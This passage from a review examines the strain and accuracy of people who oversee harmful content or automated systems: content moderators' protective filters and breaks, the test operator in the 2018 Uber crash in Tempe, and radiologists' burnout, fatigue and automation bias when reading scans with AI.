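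Seven other people tried all six techniques and then gave interviews. They preferred the pleasant videos and the cartoon filter, but associated the filter with lower accuracy. Park and colleagues report that workers who saw blurred or greyscale footage were about as accurate as those who saw the original, but do not mention accuracy for the cartoon filter. The filter with the most emotional benefit may also hide the most from reviewers.

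### Pleasant pictures during breaks

Pictures shown during a break cannot hide anything a reviewer needs to see. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) tested pictures of baby animals and beautiful landscapes because earlier research had linked both to lower stress. They also thought cute pictures might make moderators more careful, and therefore slower but more accurate.

The 387 participants were Mechanical Turk workers, nearly all of whom had moderated for a platform such as Facebook or Reddit, typically for a few hours a week. They read edited social media posts, many of them racist, sexist or threatening, and marked those that should be removed. The number of posts is 200 in the paper's summary but 400 in its methods section. Participants had a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During the breaks, one group saw only the words "Take a break!", while the others also saw a baby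 animal or a landscape. The task took about 45 minutes, and participants then completed questionnaires on stress, fatigue and emotional distress.

The pictures did not reduce any of the three. Among moderators with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures were more tired than those who saw only the words, by 0.46 to 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more distressed, by 0.64 standard deviations with animal pictures and 0.77 with landscapes. Less experienced moderators showed no significant difference. Cook and colleagues write in their discussion that the pictures also increased stress among experienced moderators, but their test found no significant effect on stress.

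They suggest that the pictures reminded experienced moderators of the vulnerable people they were trying to protect, and conclude that it is better to do nothing during a break. There are reasons to doubt this. A fault in the survey meant that participants chose one of three links instead of being assigned to a group at random, and some could have taken part twice. Nobody measured their mood beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. Because everyone had breaks, the experiment can't show whether breaks themselves help.

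Lee and colleagues' pleasant videos seemed to help, while Cook and colleagues' pictures did not. Two possible reasons are that videos are more absorbing than photographs and that car crashes upset people differently from racist abuse. Lee and colleagues' interviewees also said the videos slowed the work down.

Cook and colleagues also found that more experienced moderators were more stressed, tired and distressed, and they interpret this as harm that builds up over the years. The open Middlesex survey found no such pattern for distress, and neither study followed the same people over time.

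Cook and colleagues report no accuracy results, so their idea that cute pictures make moderators more careful remains untested. The experiment could have tested it, because participants decided which posts to remove and the researchers knew the intended answers.

### Softening written abuse

Most red-teamers and chatbot raters work with text, and blurring does little for them because the harm comes from what the words mean. Park and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, built a tool that covers the name of the group being attacked and replaces offensive words with milder ones. In a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", for example, it covered "women" and changed "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". In the full version, moderators could click to see the original words.

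The researchers divided 80 people, mostly in their twenties, into four groups of 20. Eleven of the 80 had worked as moderators. One group saw the original comments, one saw comments with the target covered, one saw the milder wording, and one used the full tool. Each person decided whether to delete or keep 100 comments, half of them hate speech, and rated how hateful each one seemed. They filled in questionnaires on mood and fatigue before and after.

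The groups that saw altered comments rated them as less hateful, but their mood was no better than the control group's and they were just as tired. In interviews, participants described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the comments. They may have felt a real benefit that the questionnaires missed, or they may have been polite because the tool's makers were interviewing them. With 20 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

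Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups. The people who saw milder wording, with or without the option to reveal the original, caught slightly more of the hate speech. They may have become more willing to delete comments rather than better at recognising hate speech. When half the comments are hateful, a group that catches more of them but has the same overall accuracy must also be deleting more harmless ones.

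The lower severity ratings would be a serious problem in some AI work. When a red-team reviewer scores a model's answer from 0 to 4, developers use that score, and milder wording could lower it without making the model any safer. Severity matters less when a moderator deletes a comment, because the decision is the same whether the comment seems bad or terrible. A tool like this is therefore better suited to removal decisions than to severity ratings.

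### Screening by AI before people look

Software can also deal with the worst material before it reaches anyone. Park and colleagues cite figures from the social network X showing that, in 2024, people had to review 99.75% of the more than two million posts it removed for hate speech. AI models have improved since then, so the share may now be lower. None of the experiments described here measured how screening the queue with an AI system first affects reviewers' strain.

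Whether screening reduces exposure depends on which posts the software takes out of the queue. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts a day, of which 100 are disturbing. If the software removes 80 of the disturbing posts, the moderator sees 20. But if it approves 800 harmless posts instead, the moderator still sees all 100 disturbing ones among the remaining 200. If the employer then refills the queue to 1,000 from the same filtered stream, the moderator would see 500 disturbing posts a day.

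Screening can also affect judgement through automation bias, because a reviewer who sees a covered or softened word knows that the software classified it as offensive. Park and colleagues prevented this by also marking words in harmless comments, but there would be no reason to do that in a working tool. A working tool would also have to find the offensive words itself. In the experiment, people had already labelled them, and the researchers picked the three best of ten rewordings that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced for each comment.

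### Tetris after exposure

These methods all change the work or the breaks within it. Another approach begins after exposure and aims to reduce intrusive memories. Gauthier and colleagues recommend that designers add features for this to moderators' software, but they tested none.

A game such as Tetris is meant to help by taking up some of a person's limited capacity for holding and manipulating mental images. A memory of something shocking takes some hours to settle, and spending part of that time rotating and fitting coloured blocks leaves less capacity for the images. The memory should then return less often or less vividly, although the person can still recall what happened. For an older memory, the person first briefly recalls the scene, which is thought to make the memory open to change again, and then plays.

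In 2018 Lalitha Iyadurai and colleagues published a trial with 71 people who had come to an emergency department in Oxford after a road accident. Some briefly recalled the accident and played Tetris, while the others logged their activities. Over the following week, the Tetris players recorded fewer than half as many intrusive memories as the others. In 2023 Iyadurai's group reported a similar trial with 86 intensive care staff who had intrusive memories of events at work. In the fourth week, staff who had received the treatment had a median of one intrusive memory, compared with ten among those still waiting for it.

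Neither trial involved moderators or AI evaluators, and neither tested whether people did their jobs better afterwards. The hospital staff are the closer comparison because they repeatedly faced distressing events at work. But a nurse can usually name the few scenes that keep coming back, while a moderator who has watched several hundred videos in a day may not know which one will. The moderator would also have to watch more videos the next morning.

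### Short tasks and mild material

| Change | Sample | Measure of strain | Effect on strain | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur, hover to clear (Das and colleagues) | Crowdworkers, nine images each | Expected exhaustion and current emotions | Less expected exhaustion, little change in emotions | None detected |
| Strong blur, fixed (Das and colleagues) | Crowdworkers, nine images each | Expected exhaustion and current emotions | Less expected exhaustion | 26.9 points lower |
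| Greyscale (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan) | Google reviewers at work | Emotions before and after | More positive emotions | No harm, by later accounts |
| Cartoon filter (Lee and colleagues) | Part of a group of 280 crowdworkers | Emotions before and after | No significant rise in negative emotions | Lower, according to interviewees |
| Pleasant videos (Lee and colleagues) | Part of a group of 280 crowdworkers | Emotions before and after | No significant rise in negative emotions | Unclear |
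| Pleasant pictures in breaks (Cook and colleagues) | 387 crowdworkers, nearly all with moderation experience | Stress, fatigue and distress afterwards | No benefit, and worse fatigue and distress among the experienced | Not reported |
| Softened text (Park and colleagues) | 80 people, 11 with moderation experience | Mood and fatigue before and after | None detected | None detected |

Apart from the Google study, these experiments lasted from a few minutes to about an hour, and most participants did not review disturbing material for a living. Das and colleagues also used clear examples and let people apply their own judgement, whereas moderators have to apply detailed rules to borderline cases.

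Researchers have good reason not to show volunteers the worst material, but leaving it out makes a filter's protective effect harder to detect. If the unfiltered material barely upsets people, a filter can't improve their mood by much. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, even the experienced moderators averaged 1.85 on a distress scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means no distress. A filter that made no difference in that experiment might still help someone who spends every day reviewing footage of child abuse.

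Even fewer studies followed up with reviewers afterwards. In a third study, Lee and colleagues had nine people review videos on three consecutive days, with the cartoon filter or the pleasant videos to help them. Three weeks later, none reported a significant change in their daily lives or emotions. That is reassuring about the task, but it gives little evidence that the techniques helped, since three days of car-crash videos might have had no lasting effect without them. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's study shows that a company can test a filter in a live queue while measuring quality and emotions. Running such a test for several months would also show whether reviewers keep using the filter when they have a target to meet.

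## The test driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the 44-year-old operator, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The difficulty for a test driver is staying alert while the car drives itself, usually without trouble. Test drivers see little of the disturbing material that content moderators review.

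The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had the car's sensor data, Vasquez's phone records and video of her from a camera inside the car, so they could tell almost to the second where she was looking when the software failed.

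### The shift

Vasquez's regular shift ran from 4 pm to 2.30 am, Friday to Monday, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, one of the investigation's supporting documents. She got home from her previous shift at 3.15 am on the day of the crash, a Sunday. She left around noon to visit her family in Tucson, 109 miles away, and she started work at 7.30 pm.

About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera recorded her taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet that operators used to log events. Her account streamed a television show from 9.16 pm until 9.59, a minute after the crash.

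The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads. Vasquez spent 34% of that moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the console. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg one lap later. In about the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds.

She did respond to an alert earlier in the drive. Just over 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was about to stop driving. She took control three seconds later, logged the event and switched the system back on.

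### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 350 feet ahead. The car also had cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving normally | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
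| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and begins a one-second delay | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
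| 0.02 | Switches off as she takes control | Turns the steering wheel at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road.

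Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Uber relied on the operator to notice such emergencies and act.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from Herzberg, and from there the driver could have seen her clearly under the streetlights. The investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. The 1.9-second figure is probably cautious, because at the deceleration that police measured there, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, and after 1.9 seconds it would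 still have been about 120 feet from Herzberg.

In a police test four days later, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. The officer knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might have needed to be closer.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

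### From two operators to one

Uber required operators to watch both the road and the system, with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. They also had to log unusual events, such as a stopped school bus or an odd manoeuvre by the car.

When Vasquez joined in June 2017, two people shared this work. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both tasks to a single operator. The company said that the new tablet had made logging simpler and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October.

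Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars the following month, so within a few weeks operators had lost both the colleague beside them and the customers in the back. The NTSB considered only the loss of the second operator. It concluded that this took away someone who might spot a hazard or remind the driver of her duties. The change also gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

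The work was repetitive. Vasquez had driven the 11.2-mile test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She had spent 152 of her 234 hours of driving for the company supervising the system. The investigators did not publish how often she had needed to intervene. Operators told them that they often saw pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so she had probably seen the car pass many such people safely.

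### Occasional checks on attention

Uber banned hand-held phones at the wheel, put up posters about the ban near the drivers' lounge in Tempe and installed a camera facing the driver's seat. The recordings could have revealed that operators were using their phones, but supervisors rarely watched them, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used these videos to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy said that using a phone while operating a test car would lead to dismissal. We can't estimate from these cases how common phone use was, because Uber did not check a random sample of drives or keep records of checks that found nothing wrong.

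Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash, and no colleague had reported her. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Supervisors could judge all three without measuring how long she kept her eyes on the road.

### Probable cause

The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by Vasquez failing to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failings at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency". It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the values and practices that shape how an organisation manages danger.

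Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no corporate safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her judgement.

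Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. It is closely related to automation bias, but a complacent operator may miss a failure without having accepted an answer from the system. The NTSB cited research that found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, in aviation crashes, and in the grounding of a passenger ship. In this research, complacency was lower when the task was simple, so giving one operator two jobs may have made the problem worse.

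The agency had already linked two crashes involving partly automated cars to drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and the other in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Those drivers also had to supervise the system constantly, but they were not professional test operators. Vasquez had completed a three-week course that included practice with dummy pedestrians, yet her crash was similar, which suggests that training alone may not solve the problem.

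The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, but the evidence in her case is indirect. The published analysis of her glances covers only the final drive, so it can't show whether her attention declined over 152 hours of supervising or had been poor since she began working alone. Comparing videos from her first and later solo shifts might have shown which.

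Vasquez's behaviour does not fit the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time that Mackworth measured in people who were trying to watch. She put her phone in place before the drive, and her longest look away came only about 15 minutes after she reached public roads. A shorter shift might still have helped her concentrate.

### Fatigue and emotional exhaustion

None of the NTSB's findings about Vasquez concerns emotional exhaustion, burnout or stress. The agency ruled out fatigue as a factor in the crash.

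Its investigators used interviews, phone records and witness accounts to reconstruct her previous three days. She had about seven hours available for sleep before the day of the crash, and more than 12 hours before her shift on the previous day. She may have slept less than that, but nothing in the record suggests that she was dozing. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes when the car hit Herzberg.

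Uber had few rules on fatigue. Operators could drive for up to 10 hours after eight hours off duty, and had to take a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours at the wheel. The company had no fatigue policy beyond a reminder to supervisors the month before the crash that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

Vasquez had also spent most of the five years before joining Uber in content moderation, according to the NTSB's document on the company's operations. The document lists her employers but does not describe the material she reviewed. Nothing in the investigation connects the crash to that work.

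Boredom is a more plausible explanation for watching television at work, but the investigators did not report measuring it either. The strongest evidence is about attention, because the investigators measured where Vasquez looked and when she reacted, and could calculate how much time a more attentive driver would have had.

### The criminal case

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She told NTSB investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's records show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes before the crash.

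The evidence that the driver was watching a programme on her personal phone is strong but indirect. Camera footage shows her looking towards the bottom of the console, but the phone there is out of view. Streaming records show that a programme was playing, but not that anyone was watching it. Investigators inferred that she was watching from these records, her repeated glances and the video of her putting the phone in the console.

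In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but advised police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino accepted a plea agreement that gave her three years of supervised probation, according to LAist. The conviction could later become a misdemeanour.

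The criminal case therefore ended with a conviction only for the operator, whereas the NTSB's safety investigation also identified failures by her employer. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign blame or legal liability.

### Two-person crews, shift limits and cameras

Uber suspended testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with new rules for operators.

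| | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One since autumn 2017 | Two |
| Maximum time in the driver's seat | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |
| Compulsory break | After 4.5 hours at most | After 2 hours |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | Automatic alert and report to a supervisor |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

When the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who then examined the video. The second operator took over the logging and also watched the road. Uber also introduced training in fatigue management and distracted driving.

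The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the cameras began to address the failures of oversight. It was judging the design of the new arrangements, and did not compare operators' attention before and after the change, or cars with one person and cars with two. Uber also changed the software, speed, route and training, so even a fall in crashes would not have shown which measure worked.

Some of the changes may have worked against each other. Uber restricted the new tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car takes about two and a half minutes to complete the loop at 25 mph, so an operator could in principle pass the same buildings almost 50 times before a compulsory break. The lower speed makes a collision less dangerous, but such a short loop could make the job more monotonous.

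A second operator helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses one hazard in ten and their lapses are independent, both will miss the same hazard only one time in a hundred. But in a real car they may get bored at the same time, distract each other by talking, or each assume the other is watching. Even so, a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a television show, and Vasquez might not have played one with someone beside her.

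Uber did not give the NTSB an exact threshold for the camera system's "several seconds". If it was three seconds, 16 of Vasquez's 23 glances in the last three minutes of the final drive would have been too short to set off a chime. During her last look down, the chime would have sounded about three seconds before impact. She had taken three seconds to take control after the alert earlier in the trip, and if she had reacted no faster this time, she would still have been too late.

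Such a camera would therefore be more useful for changing drivers' behaviour over weeks than for preventing a crash at the last moment. The 26.5-second look away on the first lap would almost certainly have triggered a report. If Vasquez had also been watching television on earlier shifts, a supervisor could have found out long before the crash. But the camera records only where the operator is looking, so someone who stares at the road while thinking about something else will appear attentive.

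Uber's internal review also recommended research into new ways to keep operators vigilant. It suggested considering technical aids, training and changes to procedures, and monitoring whether the rules on personal devices worked.

### Remote workers and robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have since changed the job by taking the operator out of the car. Waymo, for example, said in May 2024 that when one of its cars encounters an unusual situation, the software can send a request for help to a remote worker, who can view live video from the car's cameras. Waymo said the software remains in control and does not rely only on the worker's answer.

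The car alerts this worker when it needs help, as Uber's system did when Vasquez took over within three seconds. The worker therefore does not have to watch an uneventful road for hours in case the software fails. But the software can send an alert only if it detects a problem. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been far too late to get help from anyone.

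Remote work also creates a different workload, because the worker has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, give an answer and move on to another car. The strain probably depends less on the number of cars than on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes.

Suppose one worker covers 20 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and a request takes two minutes on average. The worker is busy for 20 minutes in every hour. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, a car waits an average of one minute before the worker starts on its request. With 40 cars, the worker is busy for 40 minutes an hour and the average wait rises to four minutes. With 60 cars, requests arrive as fast as the worker can handle them and the queue keeps growing.

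These numbers are invented, but they show why the number of cars per worker is a poor guide to safe staffing. A remote worker with 40 cars that rarely need help could be bored, while one with ten cars on a difficult night could be overwhelmed. Uber's rule of a break every two hours would not suit either of them very well. A fatigue rule for this job would have to account for the number of requests each person handles as well as the hours worked. A company could test such a rule by comparing the accuracy and speed of workers' answers at the start and end of a shift.

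## Radiologists who read scans with AI

Researchers have long measured both burnout and diagnostic error among radiologists. AI software marks suspicious areas on a scan or scores how likely the scan is to show disease, and the radiologist decides whether to agree. Biopsies and follow-up scans often show later whether the radiologist or the software was right, a check that content moderators' decisions rarely get.

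### A survey of 6,726 radiologists in China

For *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) invited 7,520 radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals to fill in an anonymous questionnaire between May and October 2023. About 89% did so, so self-selection could bias the results much less than in the open surveys of moderators. The most burned-out radiologists may still have been among those who did not reply.

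The radiologists reported how often they had used AI to interpret images in the past year. The 3,017 who answered "regularly" or "consistently" counted as AI users, and the 3,709 who answered "never" or "infrequently" counted as non-users. The researchers measured burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, and a high score on either exhaustion or detachment was enough to count as burnout. By this definition, 39.8% of the radiologists were burned out.

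Liu and colleagues compared the two groups with odds ratios. Among AI users, 1,293 people were burned out and 1,724 were not, which gives odds of 0.75. Among the others, 1,382 were burned out and 2,327 were not, which gives odds of 0.59. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.26, where 1 would mean no difference. Burnout was 15% more likely among AI users, at 42.9% compared with 37.3% of the others. The odds ratio shouldn't be read as a 26% higher risk, because odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when the outcome is common, as burnout was here.

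When the researchers adjusted for workload, job satisfaction and personal characteristics, the odds ratio fell to 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.33). It was 1.17 for people who used AI regularly and 1.39 for those who used it consistently. Exhaustion accounted for most of the association.

The main analysis weighted the answers so that radiologists who used AI and those who didn't were similar in the measured characteristics. After weighting, the burnout rate was 40.9% among AI users and 38.6% among the others. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would mean about one extra case of burnout for every 43 radiologists who used it.

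### Busy departments and reluctant users

The cross-sectional survey questioned everyone once, so it can't show whether AI use or burnout came first. AI users typically worked 45 hours a week and interpreted 131 images a day, compared with 40 hours and 100 images for the others. AI users were also much more likely to work in large specialised hospitals. Departments struggling to keep up may have been the first to adopt AI, when their staff were already exhausted. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that burned-out radiologists may turn to AI for help.

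Adjusting for workload only partly solves this problem. The researchers scored workload from 0 to 5, counting each of five factors only as high or low. Even after weighting, AI users read slightly more images and worked slightly longer hours. The association was stronger among the most frequent AI users, but that may be because the busiest radiologists also use AI most.

The association was clearly stronger among radiologists with low acceptance of AI, a measure that combined their knowledge, confidence, attitude and intention to use it. In this group, the odds ratio was 1.55 for regular users and 2.50 for consistent users, compared with 1.10 and 1.30 among those with high acceptance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people enjoy their work less if they must use a tool they don't want. Alternatively, some hospitals may have bought bad software, which could cause both distrust and exhaustion.

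They also describe the association as "particularly pronounced" in radiologists with high workloads, but the evidence for this is weaker. AI users with high workloads had the most burnout, as one would expect if workload alone caused it. A test of whether AI use and workload made each other's effect on burnout worse was not statistically significant. Among consistent users, the odds ratio was higher for those with low workloads (1.73) than high workloads (1.60).

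In another Chinese survey, of radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals, Fang and colleagues instead found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. They concluded that encouraging the use of AI could help to prevent burnout. Parikh and Lexa (2026) describe this study and the one by Liu and colleagues in their review, *Radiologist burnout*. Both are recent and used an established burnout questionnaire to examine AI use.

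The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues asked how often people used AI, while Fang and colleagues asked how long they had used it. A new tool could be tiring at first and helpful once people learn to use it. But Fang and colleagues' survey was also cross-sectional, and radiologists whom AI exhausted may have stopped using it or left, leaving mostly contented people among the long-term users. Parikh and Lexa consider the evidence that AI reduces burnout limited and inconclusive.

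### Fatigue and missed findings

Liu and colleagues did not record whether burned-out radiologists made more mistakes. Parikh and Lexa cite a meta-analysis in which burnout among physicians in general was associated with twice as many patient safety incidents. The studies of radiologists' accuracy mostly deal with fatigue.

For *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues had 40 radiologists and residents (doctors training in radiology) look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, half of which showed one. Each reader did this once before any clinical reading and once after a day of it. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader will find a randomly chosen fracture case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

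Krupinski and her co-workers found that the readers' average AUC fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after it. AUC does not depend on how readily a reader reports a fracture, so the drop suggests that readers became worse at telling fractures from normal bone, not just more cautious. Krupinski told Diagnostic Imaging that the difference was small, about 4%. The readers also felt more tired after work, and their eyes focused less accurately.

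Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe this experiment and several later ones.

| Readers and task | Comparison | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 radiologists and residents, fractures | Before and after a day's work | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| 22 residents, lung nodules | Before and after a day's work | 79% | 75% |
| 22 qualified radiologists, lung nodules | Before and after a day's work | No significant difference | No significant difference |
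| 40 radiologists in two groups, major fractures | Rested group and group that had worked eight hours | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| 12 radiologists and residents, bone X-rays | Daytime and the morning after a night shift | 0.926 | 0.806 |

A night shift seems to do more harm than an ordinary day, but that experiment had only 12 participants. Experience may offer some protection. The researchers measured fatigue and accuracy but did not check whether the most tired readers lost the most accuracy, so the link between the two is still partly an assumption.

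Ruutiainen and colleagues, cited by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, examined 8,062 interpretations by ten residents who worked more than ten hours in a row. The rate of major discrepancies between the residents' preliminary readings and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, analysed 2.9 million examinations at a company that reads scans remotely. They also found more major discrepancies late in shifts, in longer shifts and in busier ones. The number of days worked in a row made no significant difference, according to Health Imaging.

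A busier shift will contain more errors even if the radiologist is just as accurate, so the error rate is more informative than the number of errors. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (2024), Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues calculated error rates for CT and MRI scans of the brain and spine at one American hospital.

| Scans interpreted in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
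|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

For shifts of 67 to 90 scans, the rate was 3.03. This is 2.26 times the lowest rate, or 126% higher, though Ivanovic and colleagues report it as 226% higher. They chose the cut-off points that best separated the groups, which tends to exaggerate differences, and did not account for the length of the shift. They did not measure fatigue, so rushing could also explain the extra errors.

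Other studies found little or no effect. In the English breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram, usually in batches of about 35. In the CO-OPS trial, which covered more than a million women, half the pairs read their batches in opposite orders. If attention declined during a batch, this should have improved detection, because the two readers would no longer be least attentive on the same mammograms. Detection was the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). Readers recalled fewer women for further tests as a batch went on, apparently without missing more cancers.

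Time of day may affect false alarms more than missed cancers. The Hospitalist (2022) describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues of more than 97,000 mammograms, in which less experienced radiologists recalled more healthy women after more hours at work. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* reports no significant rise in errors on X-rays of bones and joints during evening or night shifts.

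Staffing may explain some of these differences. At the hospital described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day. The hospital limits shifts to 12 hours and gives radiologists 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. The night staff also had fewer reports to write per hour, so we can't tell how much the rest contributed.

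### When the AI is wrong

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how wrong advice affects experienced readers. Ten people from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately picked many cases the tool got wrong. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked suspicious areas in 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

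Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. Automation bias is a plausible explanation. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated on these images slightly less often.

Surprisingly, readers correctly cleared more of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked when they used it (39%) than when they worked without it (21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, which six of the ten readers wrongly marked when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it had marked three areas. The AI gave these areas suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

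Readers therefore flagged less often in both kinds of case, which suggests their response criterion became stricter. But no group read the mammograms twice without AI, so some of the change may have come from seeing them a second time.

False alarms can also make people more suspicious of a scan. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong advice also affected beginners more, reducing accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

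Asking radiologists to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's advice may not help much. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly altered the AI's advice in 30% of cases. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of these cases when they saw it from the start, and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 33.9% when they saw it after an initial reading. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI reduced both problems, but about one altered case in five still led to a biased decision.

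Radiologists can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and combined them poorly with their own information. An employer who warns staff only about automation bias could make this problem worse.

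None of these radiology experiments varied fatigue or workload, so they can't show whether tired radiologists are easier to mislead. The closest evidence comes from pathologists, who examine tissue samples. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far they moved from their own answer towards the AI's. On such a measure, someone who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has moved half the way. Time pressure, which is not the same as fatigue, significantly increased this reliance on the AI and seemed to make the errors from wrong advice more severe.

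### The Swedish mammography trial

AI is right far more often in everyday screening than in experiments built around its mistakes. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software first scored each mammogram for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

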